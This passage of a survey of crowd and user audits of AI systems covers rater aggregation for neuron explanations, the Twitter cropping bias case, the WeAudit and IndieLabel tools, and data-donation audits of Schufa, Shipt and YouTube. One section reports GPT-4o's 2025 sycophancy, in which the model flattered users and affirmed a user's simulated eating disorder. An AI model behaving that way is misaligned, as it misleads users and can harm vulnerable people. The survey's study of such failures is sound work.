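The first term in the denominator is the probability that the concept is present and the raters vote this way. The second is the probability that it is absent and they vote this way by mistake. With the team's uniform prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, three raters give these results:

| Yes votes | Majority vote | Probability that the concept is present |
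|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | No | 0.1% |
| 1 of 3 | No | 1.5% |
| 2 of 3 | Yes | 15% |
| 3 of 3 | Yes | 66% |

For two yes votes, the calculation is 0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.0068 for a picture with a lighthouse and 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77 ≈ 0.0387 for one without. Dividing 0.0068 by the sum of the two gives 15%. The method uses 0.15 as the picture's label in the correlation rather than rounding it to "no", so a doubtful picture counts a little and one with unanimous yes votes counts much more. Priors between 2% and 20% all worked well.

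A second version gives each picture its own prior, based on SigLIP's guess. If one picture has a prior of 60% and another has a prior of 0.5%, two yes votes out of three raise the first to 83% and the second to under 2%. This version had the lowest error in the team's tests. However, its labels combine human judgements with SigLIP's guesses, which matters for the results below.

The formula assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If a water tower looks like a lighthouse to most people, three yes votes for it are much weaker evidence than the formula implies. The team tried a version that allowed some pictures to be harder than others, but it did slightly worse than the simple one, perhaps because even nine ratings are too few to show how hard a picture is.

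The raters disagreed a lot. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.395 in a trial on ten neurons where the correct labels were known. Three of the researchers labelled some of the same material and reached 0.774, which means much of the disagreement came from the raters rather than the pictures. In the main study, kappa was lower, at 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for the other. Some of the explanations in that study were hard to judge. For example, one automated method sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a rater could look for in a photograph.

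Bayesian aggregation cut the number of ratings needed for each picture to about a third. Together with importance sampling, it reduced the estimated cost of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

### Which explanations did best

The $2,160 covered tests of 1,000 explanations, each using 180 pictures with three raters per picture. The explanations came from five automated methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Three of the methods, Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, choose from a list of concepts. Linear Explanations models a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 10 × lighthouse + 5 × sailing boat, but the study limited it to one concept per neuron. The other two methods, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), use language models to write free-form descriptions.

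The table shows the average correlation for each method, first with the same 5% prior for every picture and then with SigLIP's priors.

| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
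| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The team thinks this is because it was the only method designed to explain the full range of activations. The language-model methods focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which tends to make their descriptions too specific, and the quality of those descriptions varied more from neuron to neuron. A test that shows raters only the most strongly activating inputs can easily miss both weaknesses.

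The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. With the uniform prior, it beat three of the other methods but was not significantly better than CLIP-Dissect on either network. With SigLIP's priors, it was significantly better than all four. The priors may have removed noise from the human labels. They may also have favoured explanations picked by a similar model, since this version of Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its concepts. MAIA, which relies on a different model, gained by a similar proportion on ViT-B-16, so noise removal probably accounts for at least part of the change.

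A separate test supports the ranking without using crowd labels or correlation. The team used explanations from four of the methods, leaving out MAIA, to find neurons in ResNet-50 that could recognise classes of pictures the network had not been trained on. Linear Explanations found the best neurons for two collections of everyday objects and animals, and tied with CLIP-Dissect on a third collection, of places.

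The best average score was only about 0.2. Rater noise and the limit of one concept per neuron lower the scores, but many of the neurons are also hard to describe at all. One neuron in ResNet-50 is active on both trains and invertebrates, and no single concept covers the two. By contrast, an explanation of a ViT-B-16 neuron that seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats scored above 0.5. Allowing about five weighted concepts per neuron raised the score of Linear Explanations on ResNet-50 from 0.24 to 0.38 when SigLIP supplied all the labels. People could label those concepts too, but each additional concept needs its own set of labels.

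The team first screened eight methods with SigLIP. MILAN, which learned from crowdworkers' descriptions of strongly activating image regions, scored lowest, at 0.09 on ResNet-50 and 0.02 on ViT-B-16, and was not included in the crowd study. The test was not entirely fair, since MILAN was built for networks that record where in an image a neuron is active, and the ViT-B-16 neurons lack this location information.

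Using SigLIP alone, without human raters, produced an error only about 15% higher than the human study. The team found that SigLIP alone was the better choice below about 100 ratings per explanation. Between 100 and 1,000, combining SigLIP with human ratings was best; the main study used 540. Human labels alone were best only above about 1,000. These thresholds come from everyday concepts whose correct labels ImageNet already supplies, and SigLIP is likely to recognise those well. The thresholds would probably be lower for concepts it has rarely seen.

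### Rating whether a component makes sense

Crowds can also judge whether a neuron or feature has a recognisable meaning before anyone proposes an explanation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable they found neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Some of these components were chosen at random, and others belonged to circuits, which are sets of components that together account for a behaviour. The behaviour here was matching a verb to its subject ("the parents are", not "the parents is").

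The crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. They also rated the features in circuits as more interpretable than random features, which is encouraging because researchers most need to understand the features in circuits. In circuits built from features, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance on the verb task, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison somewhat favors features, since their circuits also include terms for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Still, a person can read through 100 components but could hardly do the same with 1,500.

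A high rating shows that somebody saw a pattern, but not that the component responds to it. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender always matched profession, so the classifier could rely on either. A human judge picked out which of the classifier's features seemed irrelevant to profession, and the researchers switched those off. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54%, close to chance. If the judge had badly misread the features, switching them off would probably not have had this effect. The test needed one careful judge rather than a crowd, but it checks much more than a rating does because it measures what happens when researchers act on the judge's choices.

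For vision models, the largest body of human evidence comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception through many simple, controlled judgements. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people pictures that activated a unit strongly and pictures that activated it weakly. Participants then chose which of two new pictures would activate the unit more. Random guessing would be right half the time, and participants did not have to describe the pattern in words. The study included more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and neither larger models nor larger training sets helped.

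This task avoids the problem of vague wording, and its answers can be scored objectively because the researchers know the real activations. However, it relies mainly on pictures near the two extremes of activation, so participants would score very well on the lighthouse neuron from the example without learning anything about the boats.

A year later, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a computer measure of how similar two pictures look to people, and used that measure to make the same choice. Its results agreed well with the earlier human responses, and the researchers checked its predictions in a new study with people. They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models, far more than any crowd could have covered. They found that models which classify pictures more accurately tend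 to have units that are harder to interpret. The researchers still needed the human answers to know whether the automated score measured anything that people would recognise.

### Concepts that raters do not know

*Beyond Top Activations* warns that its method may favour simple explanations over ones that require specialist knowledge. Mechanical Turk workers can recognise a goat, but few could reliably tell an Alpine ibex from a chamois. If a neuron is active only on ibex, "Alpine ibex" is a better explanation than "mountain goats". But raters who confuse ibex with chamois will give "Alpine ibex" noisy labels, which lower its correlation with the neuron's activity. They will make few mistakes labelling "mountain goats", so the vaguer explanation can score higher.

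Bayesian aggregation does not solve this problem, because it assumes the same error rate for every concept. Adding raters does not help either if they all make the same mistake. The team suggest recruiting people who know the subject when the explanations require it. For ibex, that could mean a hill walker or a zookeeper.

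## How users audit AI systems they use

Users of a deployed system often start an audit themselves, without a researcher choosing what they examine, because the system has just done something that looks wrong to them. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses its title phrase for the ways people detect, question and try to understand a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. The paper gives an example of why this can work when professional testing fails. One product team spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, but learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

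### Audits that nobody organised

Shen and colleagues divide an everyday audit into four stages. It begins when somebody runs into a problem, usually by accident. That person then tells others, who may tell more people. Next, users suggest explanations and test them with different inputs. Finally, they push for a remedy through press coverage, lawsuits or complaints to the company. Sometimes users supply the remedy themselves. When TikTok users concluded that the app was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, some of them watched and commented on those videos to help them spread. An audit can skip stages, return to earlier ones or stop at any point.

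A user audit with weak evidence can attract more attention than one with strong evidence. Small business owners suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that had refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forums, and close to 700 lawsuits followed, but none succeeded and nobody proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest possible mark for everything found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this by filling in the form, yet the discovery got little publicity. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp audit drew more attention because its users had their livelihoods at stake and could talk to each other. Booking.com's users could only leave warnings inside their hotel reviews. The site eventually lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests choose their own overall score.

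Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases by searching news and social media, so the collection favours complaints that became well known. It can't be used to estimate how often users are right, or how many complaints nobody takes up. Although the audits are described as "everyday", in nine of the 15 cases a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur started the audit or built the tool for it. One of them was Latanya Sweeney, a professor who searched for her own name and saw an advertisement linking it to an arrest record.

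### The image-cropping complaint

In September 2020 a Twitter user named Colin Madland posted screenshots of a video call in which the software had failed to recognise his Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to make previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture so that the two men changed places and posted it again, but the preview still showed only him.

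Thousands of people joined the discussion, and many ran their own tests. One user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and Twitter's cropped preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie was the cause, the user swapped the tie colours, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or used cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering lead at Twitter joined in to say that the cropping system did not use facial recognition, which ruled out explanations that relied on it.

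These were proper experiments because each changed one thing and kept the rest the same. Flipping the picture ruled out position as the explanation, and swapping the ties ruled out their colour. But this was shown only for those photographs, and photographs of two men differ in many other ways, such as lighting and expression.

Shen and colleagues distinguish complaints that need only one example from complaints that need a comparison. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", one example was enough, because the app should never do that to anyone. The claim that Twitter's system favours white people is about a pattern, so testing it requires many pairs of pictures. At the time, one user warned against drawing conclusions from single examples, and another ran 92 trials with a research collection of face photographs, according to *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat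 and Mishra, 2021), a study of the complaint by three Twitter employees.

### What larger tests of the cropping found

Twitter's cropping system used a model trained on records of where people look in pictures. The model gave every region a "saliency" score, predicting how likely it was to draw the eye, and the system centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. Yee and colleagues argue that this last step can amplify a small bias. Suppose two faces in a picture score 0.81 and 0.80. The preview shows only the first face, even though the scores are almost equal. If faces from one group usually score slightly higher, the preview will usually show those faces and leave out the others.

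Twitter had checked its image-cropping algorithm for bias before launch. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes a test that joined two faces from different groups in one picture and recorded which face contained the highest score, 200 times for each pair of groups. Twitter said that its analyses to that point had shown no racial or gender bias. *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the results of a later, larger test as differences from parity, where parity means that each picture has a 50% chance of being chosen.

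| People compared | Group favoured | Difference from parity |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white people | White people | 4% |
| Black and white women | White women | 7% |
| Black and white men | White men | 2% |
| Men and women | Women | 8% |

The users were right that the system favoured white people, though by much less than their examples suggested. If 4% means that the crop landed on the white person in 54 of every 100 pairs, it landed on the Black person in the other 46. People had no reason to share those 46, so the examples that spread were probably not typical. A difference this small is hard to detect. A test of 200 pairs has only about a one in five chance of giving a statistically significant result, and a test of 92 pairs about one in nine, so neither the company's first test nor the user's could have settled the question.

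Users had posted examples in which the crop chose men over women, but in the larger test it chose women more often. Users had also complained that it focused on women's bodies. That complaint went back to January 2019, when the preview of a news site's picture of two men and two women cut off both women's heads and centred on their chests. Twitter tested 100 pictures from each group. About three in 100 crops missed the head, and those landed on things such as the number on a sports jersey. This is good evidence that the crop didn't commonly focus on women's bodies, but finding no such crop in 100 pictures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

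Twitter stopped using the automatic crop for photographs of standard shape and began showing people an accurate preview before they posted. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. Yee and colleagues had recommended dropping the saliency crop partly because even perfect parity between groups would leave users without control over how they appeared. The complaint therefore led to a change that did not depend on the size of the measured bias. Twitter later offered a bounty for finding further biases in the cropping algorithm.

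The 2019 complaint about the same algorithm had attracted only a handful of people and changed nothing. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but leave the question open. A company that investigates only popular complaints will miss some that deserve a test.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous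 version.

Meanwhile, users had been collecting examples. A post on the company's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained of absurd praise and quoted a reply that called the user "divine and chosen". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg account of another user, who tested ChatGPT by pretending to have an eating disorder. This user wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations that celebrated this state, which ChatGPT supplied. One such reply is enough to show a fault, but showing that the update made the fault more common would require a comparison with the earlier version.

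Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run its standard sets of test questions, which gave generally good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

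Users therefore approved the update before release and complained about it afterwards. A thumbs-up is a reaction to a single answer, and flattering answers are pleasant to receive, whereas someone who posts a screenshot has considered whether the model should talk that way. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal in training the update, and it believes that this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, so users' ratings probably helped cause the problem that their complaints helped expose. OpenAI's shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

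It isn't clear how much the public complaints contributed to the decision to withdraw the update, because OpenAI cites "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback" without separating them. Complaints may also have influenced how much the company disclosed. Willison (2025) had criticised OpenAI's first explanation on his blog as "relatively thin" and was pleased with the second, which described how the company tests its updates. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases, so automated tests can now check for a fault that users noticed.

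### Predicting what one user would object to

Everyday audits depend on what people happen to come across. To examine a system more thoroughly, a user would have to judge thousands of outputs. IndieLabel, a 2022 tool by Lam and colleagues, reduces that work. Deng and colleagues, who built WeAudit, describe IndieLabel as a way for people without technical training to audit models that classify the sentiment of texts. The user labels a few comments, and the software predicts how they would label the rest. It then compares those predictions with the model's own labels, and the user can investigate the largest differences.

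The predictions come from collaborative filtering, a method that online shops also use to recommend products. It predicts the user's ratings from those of people who have agreed with the user so far, on the assumption that they will keep agreeing. In this invented example, people rate how hostile a comment is, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very hostile). The user has rated only the first three comments.

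| Comment | User | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Model under audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "You people never change" | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. "I'd kill for a coffee" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3. "Know your place" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4. "She's clever, considering where she's from" | ? | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. "Come here, you idiot, I've missed you" | ? | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 6. "The referee should be ashamed" | ? | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

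A simple version of the method adds up the differences between the user and each rater on the first three comments. The total is 0 for A, 2 for B and 10 for C, who seems to react to individual words and miss the tone. Each rater then gets a weight of 1/(1 + total difference), which is 1 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.09 for C. The user's predicted rating for comment 4 is the weighted average of theirs:

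(1 × 4 + 0.33 × 3 + 0.09 × 0) / (1 + 0.33 + 0.09) ≈ 3.5

The same calculation gives about 1.0 for comment 5 and 1.9 for comment 6. By this user's standards, the model's rating of 1 for comment 4 is probably too lenient, its rating of 3 for comment 5 is probably too strict, and its rating for comment 6 is about right. The software would therefore show the user comments 4 and 5 first, perhaps with similar ones. Working systems use the same principle with many more raters and more complex formulas.

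A plain average of the three raters would have given comment 4 a rating of 2.3, hiding nearly half of the gap between this user and the model. Collaborative filtering keeps this user's standards separate from the majority's, unlike the votes on galaxies or lighthouses, where the aim was one correct answer. But the method relies on other people's ratings. If a comment contains an insult that only people from the user's region would recognise, and none of the raters comes from there, the software will predict that the user finds it harmless, and the comment will never appear as a lead. A large gap may also come from an error in the prediction rather than in the model, so the user needs to read the comment before reporting it.

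### WeAudit's two loops

WeAudit is for image generators, which have no fixed list of outputs to label and require users to invent the inputs. Deng and colleagues organised it as two loops with six activities. In the investigation loop, a user explores prompts, inspects the pictures, reflects on whom they might harm and reports the findings. In the deliberation loop, users discuss each other's reports and verify them. Reflecting and reporting belong to both loops, because a report gives other people something to discuss and the discussion may suggest new prompts.

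The design drew on the preliminary study of 11 users and the interviews with seven practitioners mentioned earlier. Users often sensed that something was wrong with a picture but couldn't explain why. One compared "rich people" with "poor people" and noticed that all the poor people were dressed in the same style, but couldn't say why this was a problem. Examples helped users start, but some then tried little beyond them. The practitioners wanted to know what the user saw, why it was harmful and to whom. They also warned that an unusual report may be noise or the only report from a group with few testers.

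WeAudit shows the results of two prompts side by side, keeps a history of earlier prompts and offers 50 examples from expert audits. It also shows which topics other users have covered least. In the report form, users describe what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. They can also tick a box to say that the report concerns their own identity.

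Deng and colleagues tested the tool with 45 students at an American university, who used it to audit the image generator Stable Diffusion and submitted 164 reports. The study lasted three weeks, but the audit took 40 minutes. The rest of the time was for voluntary discussion on a forum, where 17 students posted 62 comments.

About 74% of the reports compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until seeing them next to the much higher-quality pictures for "Indian people". Other students noticed problems only when they looked back through their history. The students focused mostly on race and gender, which accounted for 37% and 32% of the 205 tags for affected groups. Showing people the neglected topics led some to try one, including a student who chose disability, but coverage remained uneven.

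### What made a report usable, and what the study leaves open

Ten practitioners, three of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews, then reviewed the reports. They found the answers about why something was harmful, and to whom, more useful than the simple preferences they usually collect. One valued the box about identity because it would help the team decide how much weight to give a report without asking for detailed personal data. All ten learned from the forum, where one student objected that the pictures of an angry person and an angry woman had very similar expressions. Practitioners said such exchanges explained why people disagreed, while a majority vote would only have counted the disagreements.

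Dozens of reports were still hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues suspect this was partly because the form did not ask where someone would use the picture. A stereotyped picture of a nurse may matter more in a recruitment leaflet than in a private joke. Some students found it hard to say who would be harmed when they did not know the setting. Practitioners also asked for a rating of how serious each harm was.

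For verification, 84 crowdworkers judged the reports. On average, about 80% of them agreed that they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the crowdworkers did not, possibly because few of the crowdworkers belonged to the same group as the reporter. This kind of check measures whether a report is clear and persuasive, but doesn't establish whether the model behaves as the report claims.

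That gap matters because image generators are partly random. One student's comment mentions six pictures for a prompt. Suppose two prompts each produce a woman half the time, and a user generates six pictures for each. The number of women will differ by three or more about one time in seven. Students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and five such comparisons give a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one difference that large by luck. Generating the pictures again, perhaps 50 for each prompt, would take little effort and would remove most of these false alarms.

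The study is also weak evidence that WeAudit improves audits. Deng and colleagues describe no control group, so we don't know what the same students would have found with an ordinary image generator and a blank form. The students spent 83% of their auditing time on the comparison page, which shows that they liked it or found it convenient. Those who looked at more examples reported more harms per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but keen students may have done more of both, and some reports were slight variations on the examples. Deng and colleagues say that users surfaced previously undetected harms. Most of the cases they describe involve harms that a student had overlooked at first, and specialists may not have overlooked them.

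These participants were also not typical users, since 24 of the 45 students studied computer science or engineering. Deng and colleagues chose students to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of the tool. That is reasonable, but the study therefore doesn't show how well the tool works for the people it is meant for. The practitioners described how they might use the reports but did not change a product. Some said they would prioritise reports that surprised other users, and Deng and colleagues suspect that these practitioners wanted to avoid bad publicity.

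### Harms that appear only in continuing use

An assistant that remembers its users is harder to audit than Stable Diffusion, which is the same model for everyone, because the assistant may answer the same question differently for each user. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that current audits will miss much of the harm such assistants do. The position paper contains no new data. It covers harms that people recognise and report themselves, and excludes outputs that nearly everyone would condemn, such as slurs.

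Cha criticises three assumptions in audits. The first is that an auditor can identify harm outside real use, typically by sending prompts to a model with no memory of earlier conversations. The second is that members of a group agree about what harms them, although two people of the same ethnicity may read the same reply differently. Audits also tend to treat harm as fixed. Cha imagines a user who at first enjoys recommendations for food from their own culture, but finds them reductive after learning to recognise how such recommendations can stereotype people.

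Cha argues that relying on further personalisation, where the assistant learns what each person dislikes, would put most of the work on the people whom the default behaviour suits least. They would see more harmful replies, have to correct more of them and reveal more about themselves in the process. Cha proposes instead letting people flag a reply during a conversation, explain the problem if they wish, and adopt or reject descriptions of harm that others have written. Deng and colleagues had also suggested building audit features into the products themselves.

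Someone who has used an assistant for several months has information that a tester lacks. They know what the assistant has been told over that time, whether its tone has changed, and what happened after they took its advice. They also know how a reply felt, which no outside test can measure. The GPT-4o episode gives this argument some support. OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy, and the company reports that memory made it worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a broad effect.

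But the same episode is evidence against the stronger claim that simulated audits can't find such harms, because the user found the harm by pretending to have an eating disorder, which is a simulation. Testers can also give an artificial user a long history. Shen and colleagues describe "sock puppet" audits, in which researchers create fake accounts to see how a system responds to different kinds of user. A tester could use a fake account to tell an assistant about a failing business for weeks, then ask whether to borrow more money. But testers can't easily guess which of countless possible histories will cause trouble. Real users are most valuable for suggesting where to look, and a simulation can then check whether the problem is real.

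Cha says that flags should not count as ground truth, but leaves open how anyone should check an individual report. Part of the answer is to check each claim in a report separately. Suppose a user says that an assistant has become condescending since learning that she left school at 16. An exported log can show what the assistant wrote, and is better than a screenshot, which can leave out earlier messages. To find out whether memory is responsible, somebody could send the same question ten times with her history available and ten times without it, then have the replies rated by people who don't know which are which. If they rated nine of the first ten replies as condescending and only one of the second ten, her history would almost certainly be the cause.

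The claim that the replies hurt her is different, because her own account is the best evidence for it. Other people can say whether they would have felt the same, but their disagreement would not prove her wrong. The test with and without her history requires her to hand over the record of everything she has told the assistant, which is the loss of privacy that Cha worries about. The company could run the comparison without showing the record to anyone outside, but then outsiders would have to trust the company's result.

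Users cannot notice some problems from their own interactions alone. Cha cites a study in which a GPT model was more likely to recommend the film *Black Panther* to users whose names suggested they were Black. A user who got this recommendation would see nothing odd about it, because the film is popular. Researchers found the pattern only by comparing the recommendations for many names, and finding similar patterns in people's real histories would take records from many users.

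## Citizen audits built on donated data

Data donation means sharing records of what a system showed you or did to you, so that others can look for patterns across many people. Volunteers export their account history, send screenshots or install a browser extension that logs what they see. Organisers convert the records to a common format, discard the unusable ones and compare groups of people or periods of time.

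Researchers can also make comparisons using fake accounts, whose behaviour they control completely. But a fake account has no credit history and earns no wages, and researchers have to guess how a real person would use it. Donated records come from people who used the system for their own reasons. Between 2018 and 2022, campaigners used donated records to examine credit scores, delivery pay and video recommendations, and researchers now apply the same method to chatbots.

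### Photographed credit records

In early 2018 two German non-profits, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, started a project called OpenSCHUFA to find out how Schufa, the country's best-known credit agency, calculates its scores. People could ask Schufa for their own record, and the project raised money for software that would read a photograph or scan of it. The project also planned to ask people who donated their records for details such as age, gender, income and postcode.

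The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) counted more than 30,000 requests to Schufa for personal records through the project, but only about 3,000 donations of those records. Data journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the records, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*. They stressed that the data was "by no means representative".

Some findings did not need a representative sample. Schufa used several versions of its scores at once, and in one case two versions differed by up to 10 per cent, so a customer's score could depend on which version the bank had bought. Schufa held at most three pieces of information on almost a quarter of donors. Young men often had worse scores, but the organisers could not tell how much age or sex contributed.

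They also found people with bad scores and no record of debts or defaults, and concluded that the scoring procedure was "broken". That conclusion doesn't follow, because a credit score is a prediction, and someone who has never missed a payment may still resemble people who later did. Testing the prediction requires information about people's finances that Schufa's records lack. *Over 40,000 CRIF queries*, by the privacy organisation noyb, announces a plan to test another credit agency, CRIF, by comparing more than 28,000 scores with people's actual finances.

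Schufa answered the journalists' questions at length but forbade them to quote or summarise the answers. The organisers had planned to fill gaps in the sample by appealing to under-represented groups. However, after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, Schufa gave individuals much less information, and the project could not use the new records.

### Comparing pay under two formulas

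In 2020 Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company owned by Target, replaced its pay formula with an algorithm that it did not explain. Some workers thought their pay had fallen. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining With the Black-Box*, describe the Shipt Calculator, a chatbot that Calacci built with worker-organisers to check whether pay had fallen. Workers texted the chatbot screenshots of their pay, and software extracted the figures. Each record included the cost of the order, the worker's total pay, the tip and any bonus, according to MIT Media Lab.

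The organisers knew the old formula, so they could calculate what each order would have paid before the change. This was a much better comparison than OpenSCHUFA had, because it compared pay for the same worker and the same order. Their report, *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, covers 6,503 data points from 213 workers, 41% of whom earned less under the new system. Calacci and Pentland's analysis of 140 workers also found that 41% had lost pay. Noor reports in *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* that those workers earned 11% less on an average trip.

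Shipt responded that average base pay had remained consistent. Calacci and Pentland found that average pay per order had risen, but an average can rise while many workers' pay falls. Suppose five workers each earned $10 an order under the old formula. If two now earn $8.90 and three earn $11, the average has risen to $10.16 even though two workers have lost 11%. A worker who sees only her own receipts can't tell whether others have lost pay too, and an average published by the company doesn't show the losses. In October 2020, workers in Birmingham, Alabama, went on strike, partly to demand that Shipt disclose how the algorithm set their pay.

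### RegretsReporter

*YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes a much larger campaign by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed RegretsReporter, an extension with a button for reporting any YouTube video they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Each report recorded whether the volunteer had reached the video through a search or a recommendation, and could include up to five YouTube pages visited beforehand. To measure how often volunteers reported regrets relative to how much they watched, the extension also counted the videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones.

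Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people took part, and 1,662 of them submitted 3,362 reports. Mozilla excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports. It also stopped counting the viewing of anyone who had made no report for 56 days. That rule raises regret rates because the viewing it removes contains no reported regrets.

Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos that YouTube recommended to them and 9.6 of every 10,000 that they found by searching. The reporting rate was 17.5 per 10,000 in countries where English is not the main language, compared with 11.0 where it is. Mozilla concluded that "the algorithm is the problem", but people may be more willing to report a video that YouTube recommended than one they looked for. Mozilla also emphasises that 71% of reports were about recommended videos. That share is weak evidence against recommendations on its own, because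 they drive about 70% of viewing time, according to a YouTube estimate that Mozilla cites.

Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed about a third of the reports. Based on their answers, Mozilla estimated that 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube, or should not have been recommended, under YouTube's own rules. Some reports described a pattern that no single video could show. For example, one volunteer who mainly watched wilderness survival videos kept getting recommendations for far-right channels.

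### A randomised test of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla's next study, from December 2021 to June 2022, tested whether viewers can stop unwanted recommendations. A new version of the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned volunteers to six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a "dislike", "not interested" or "don't recommend channel" message, or removed the video from the viewer's history. In the control group, the button did nothing. The sixth group had no button, to test whether adding one made people give more feedback.

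The study included 22,722 volunteers, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Research assistants labelled 44,434 pairs of rejected videos and later recommendations, counting a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The table shows the reductions Gizmodo reported. Its last column applies them to the control group's overall rate of about 23 bad recommendations per 1,000, from Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*.

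| Message sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Estimated number left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 23 |
| Not interested | 11% | 20 |
| Dislike | 12% | 20 |
| Remove from history | 29% | 16 |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 13 |

The estimates assume that the buttons work equally well on all recommendations, which is uncertain because the research assistants mostly labelled pairs that a model had selected. The selection included many pairs likely to be bad, so 39% of the control group's selected pairs were bad, compared with about 2.3% of its recommendations overall. Tubefilter mistakenly reported the 39% as the share of control-group participants who received bad recommendations. Mozilla notes that the absolute rates for the labelled pairs are unrepresentative but considers the comparisons between groups valid.

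YouTube objected that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable objection to counting every similar video as a failure, but it doesn't apply to a simpler measure in the same study, how often YouTube recommended a channel the viewer had rejected. These made up about 0.4% of recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the group that sent "don't recommend channel", so the button prevented most of these recommendations, but not all.

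### Donated chatbot conversations

Chatbot histories contain far more than video watch histories, and a harmful exchange may build up over thousands of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Users or family members shared the logs, some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation.

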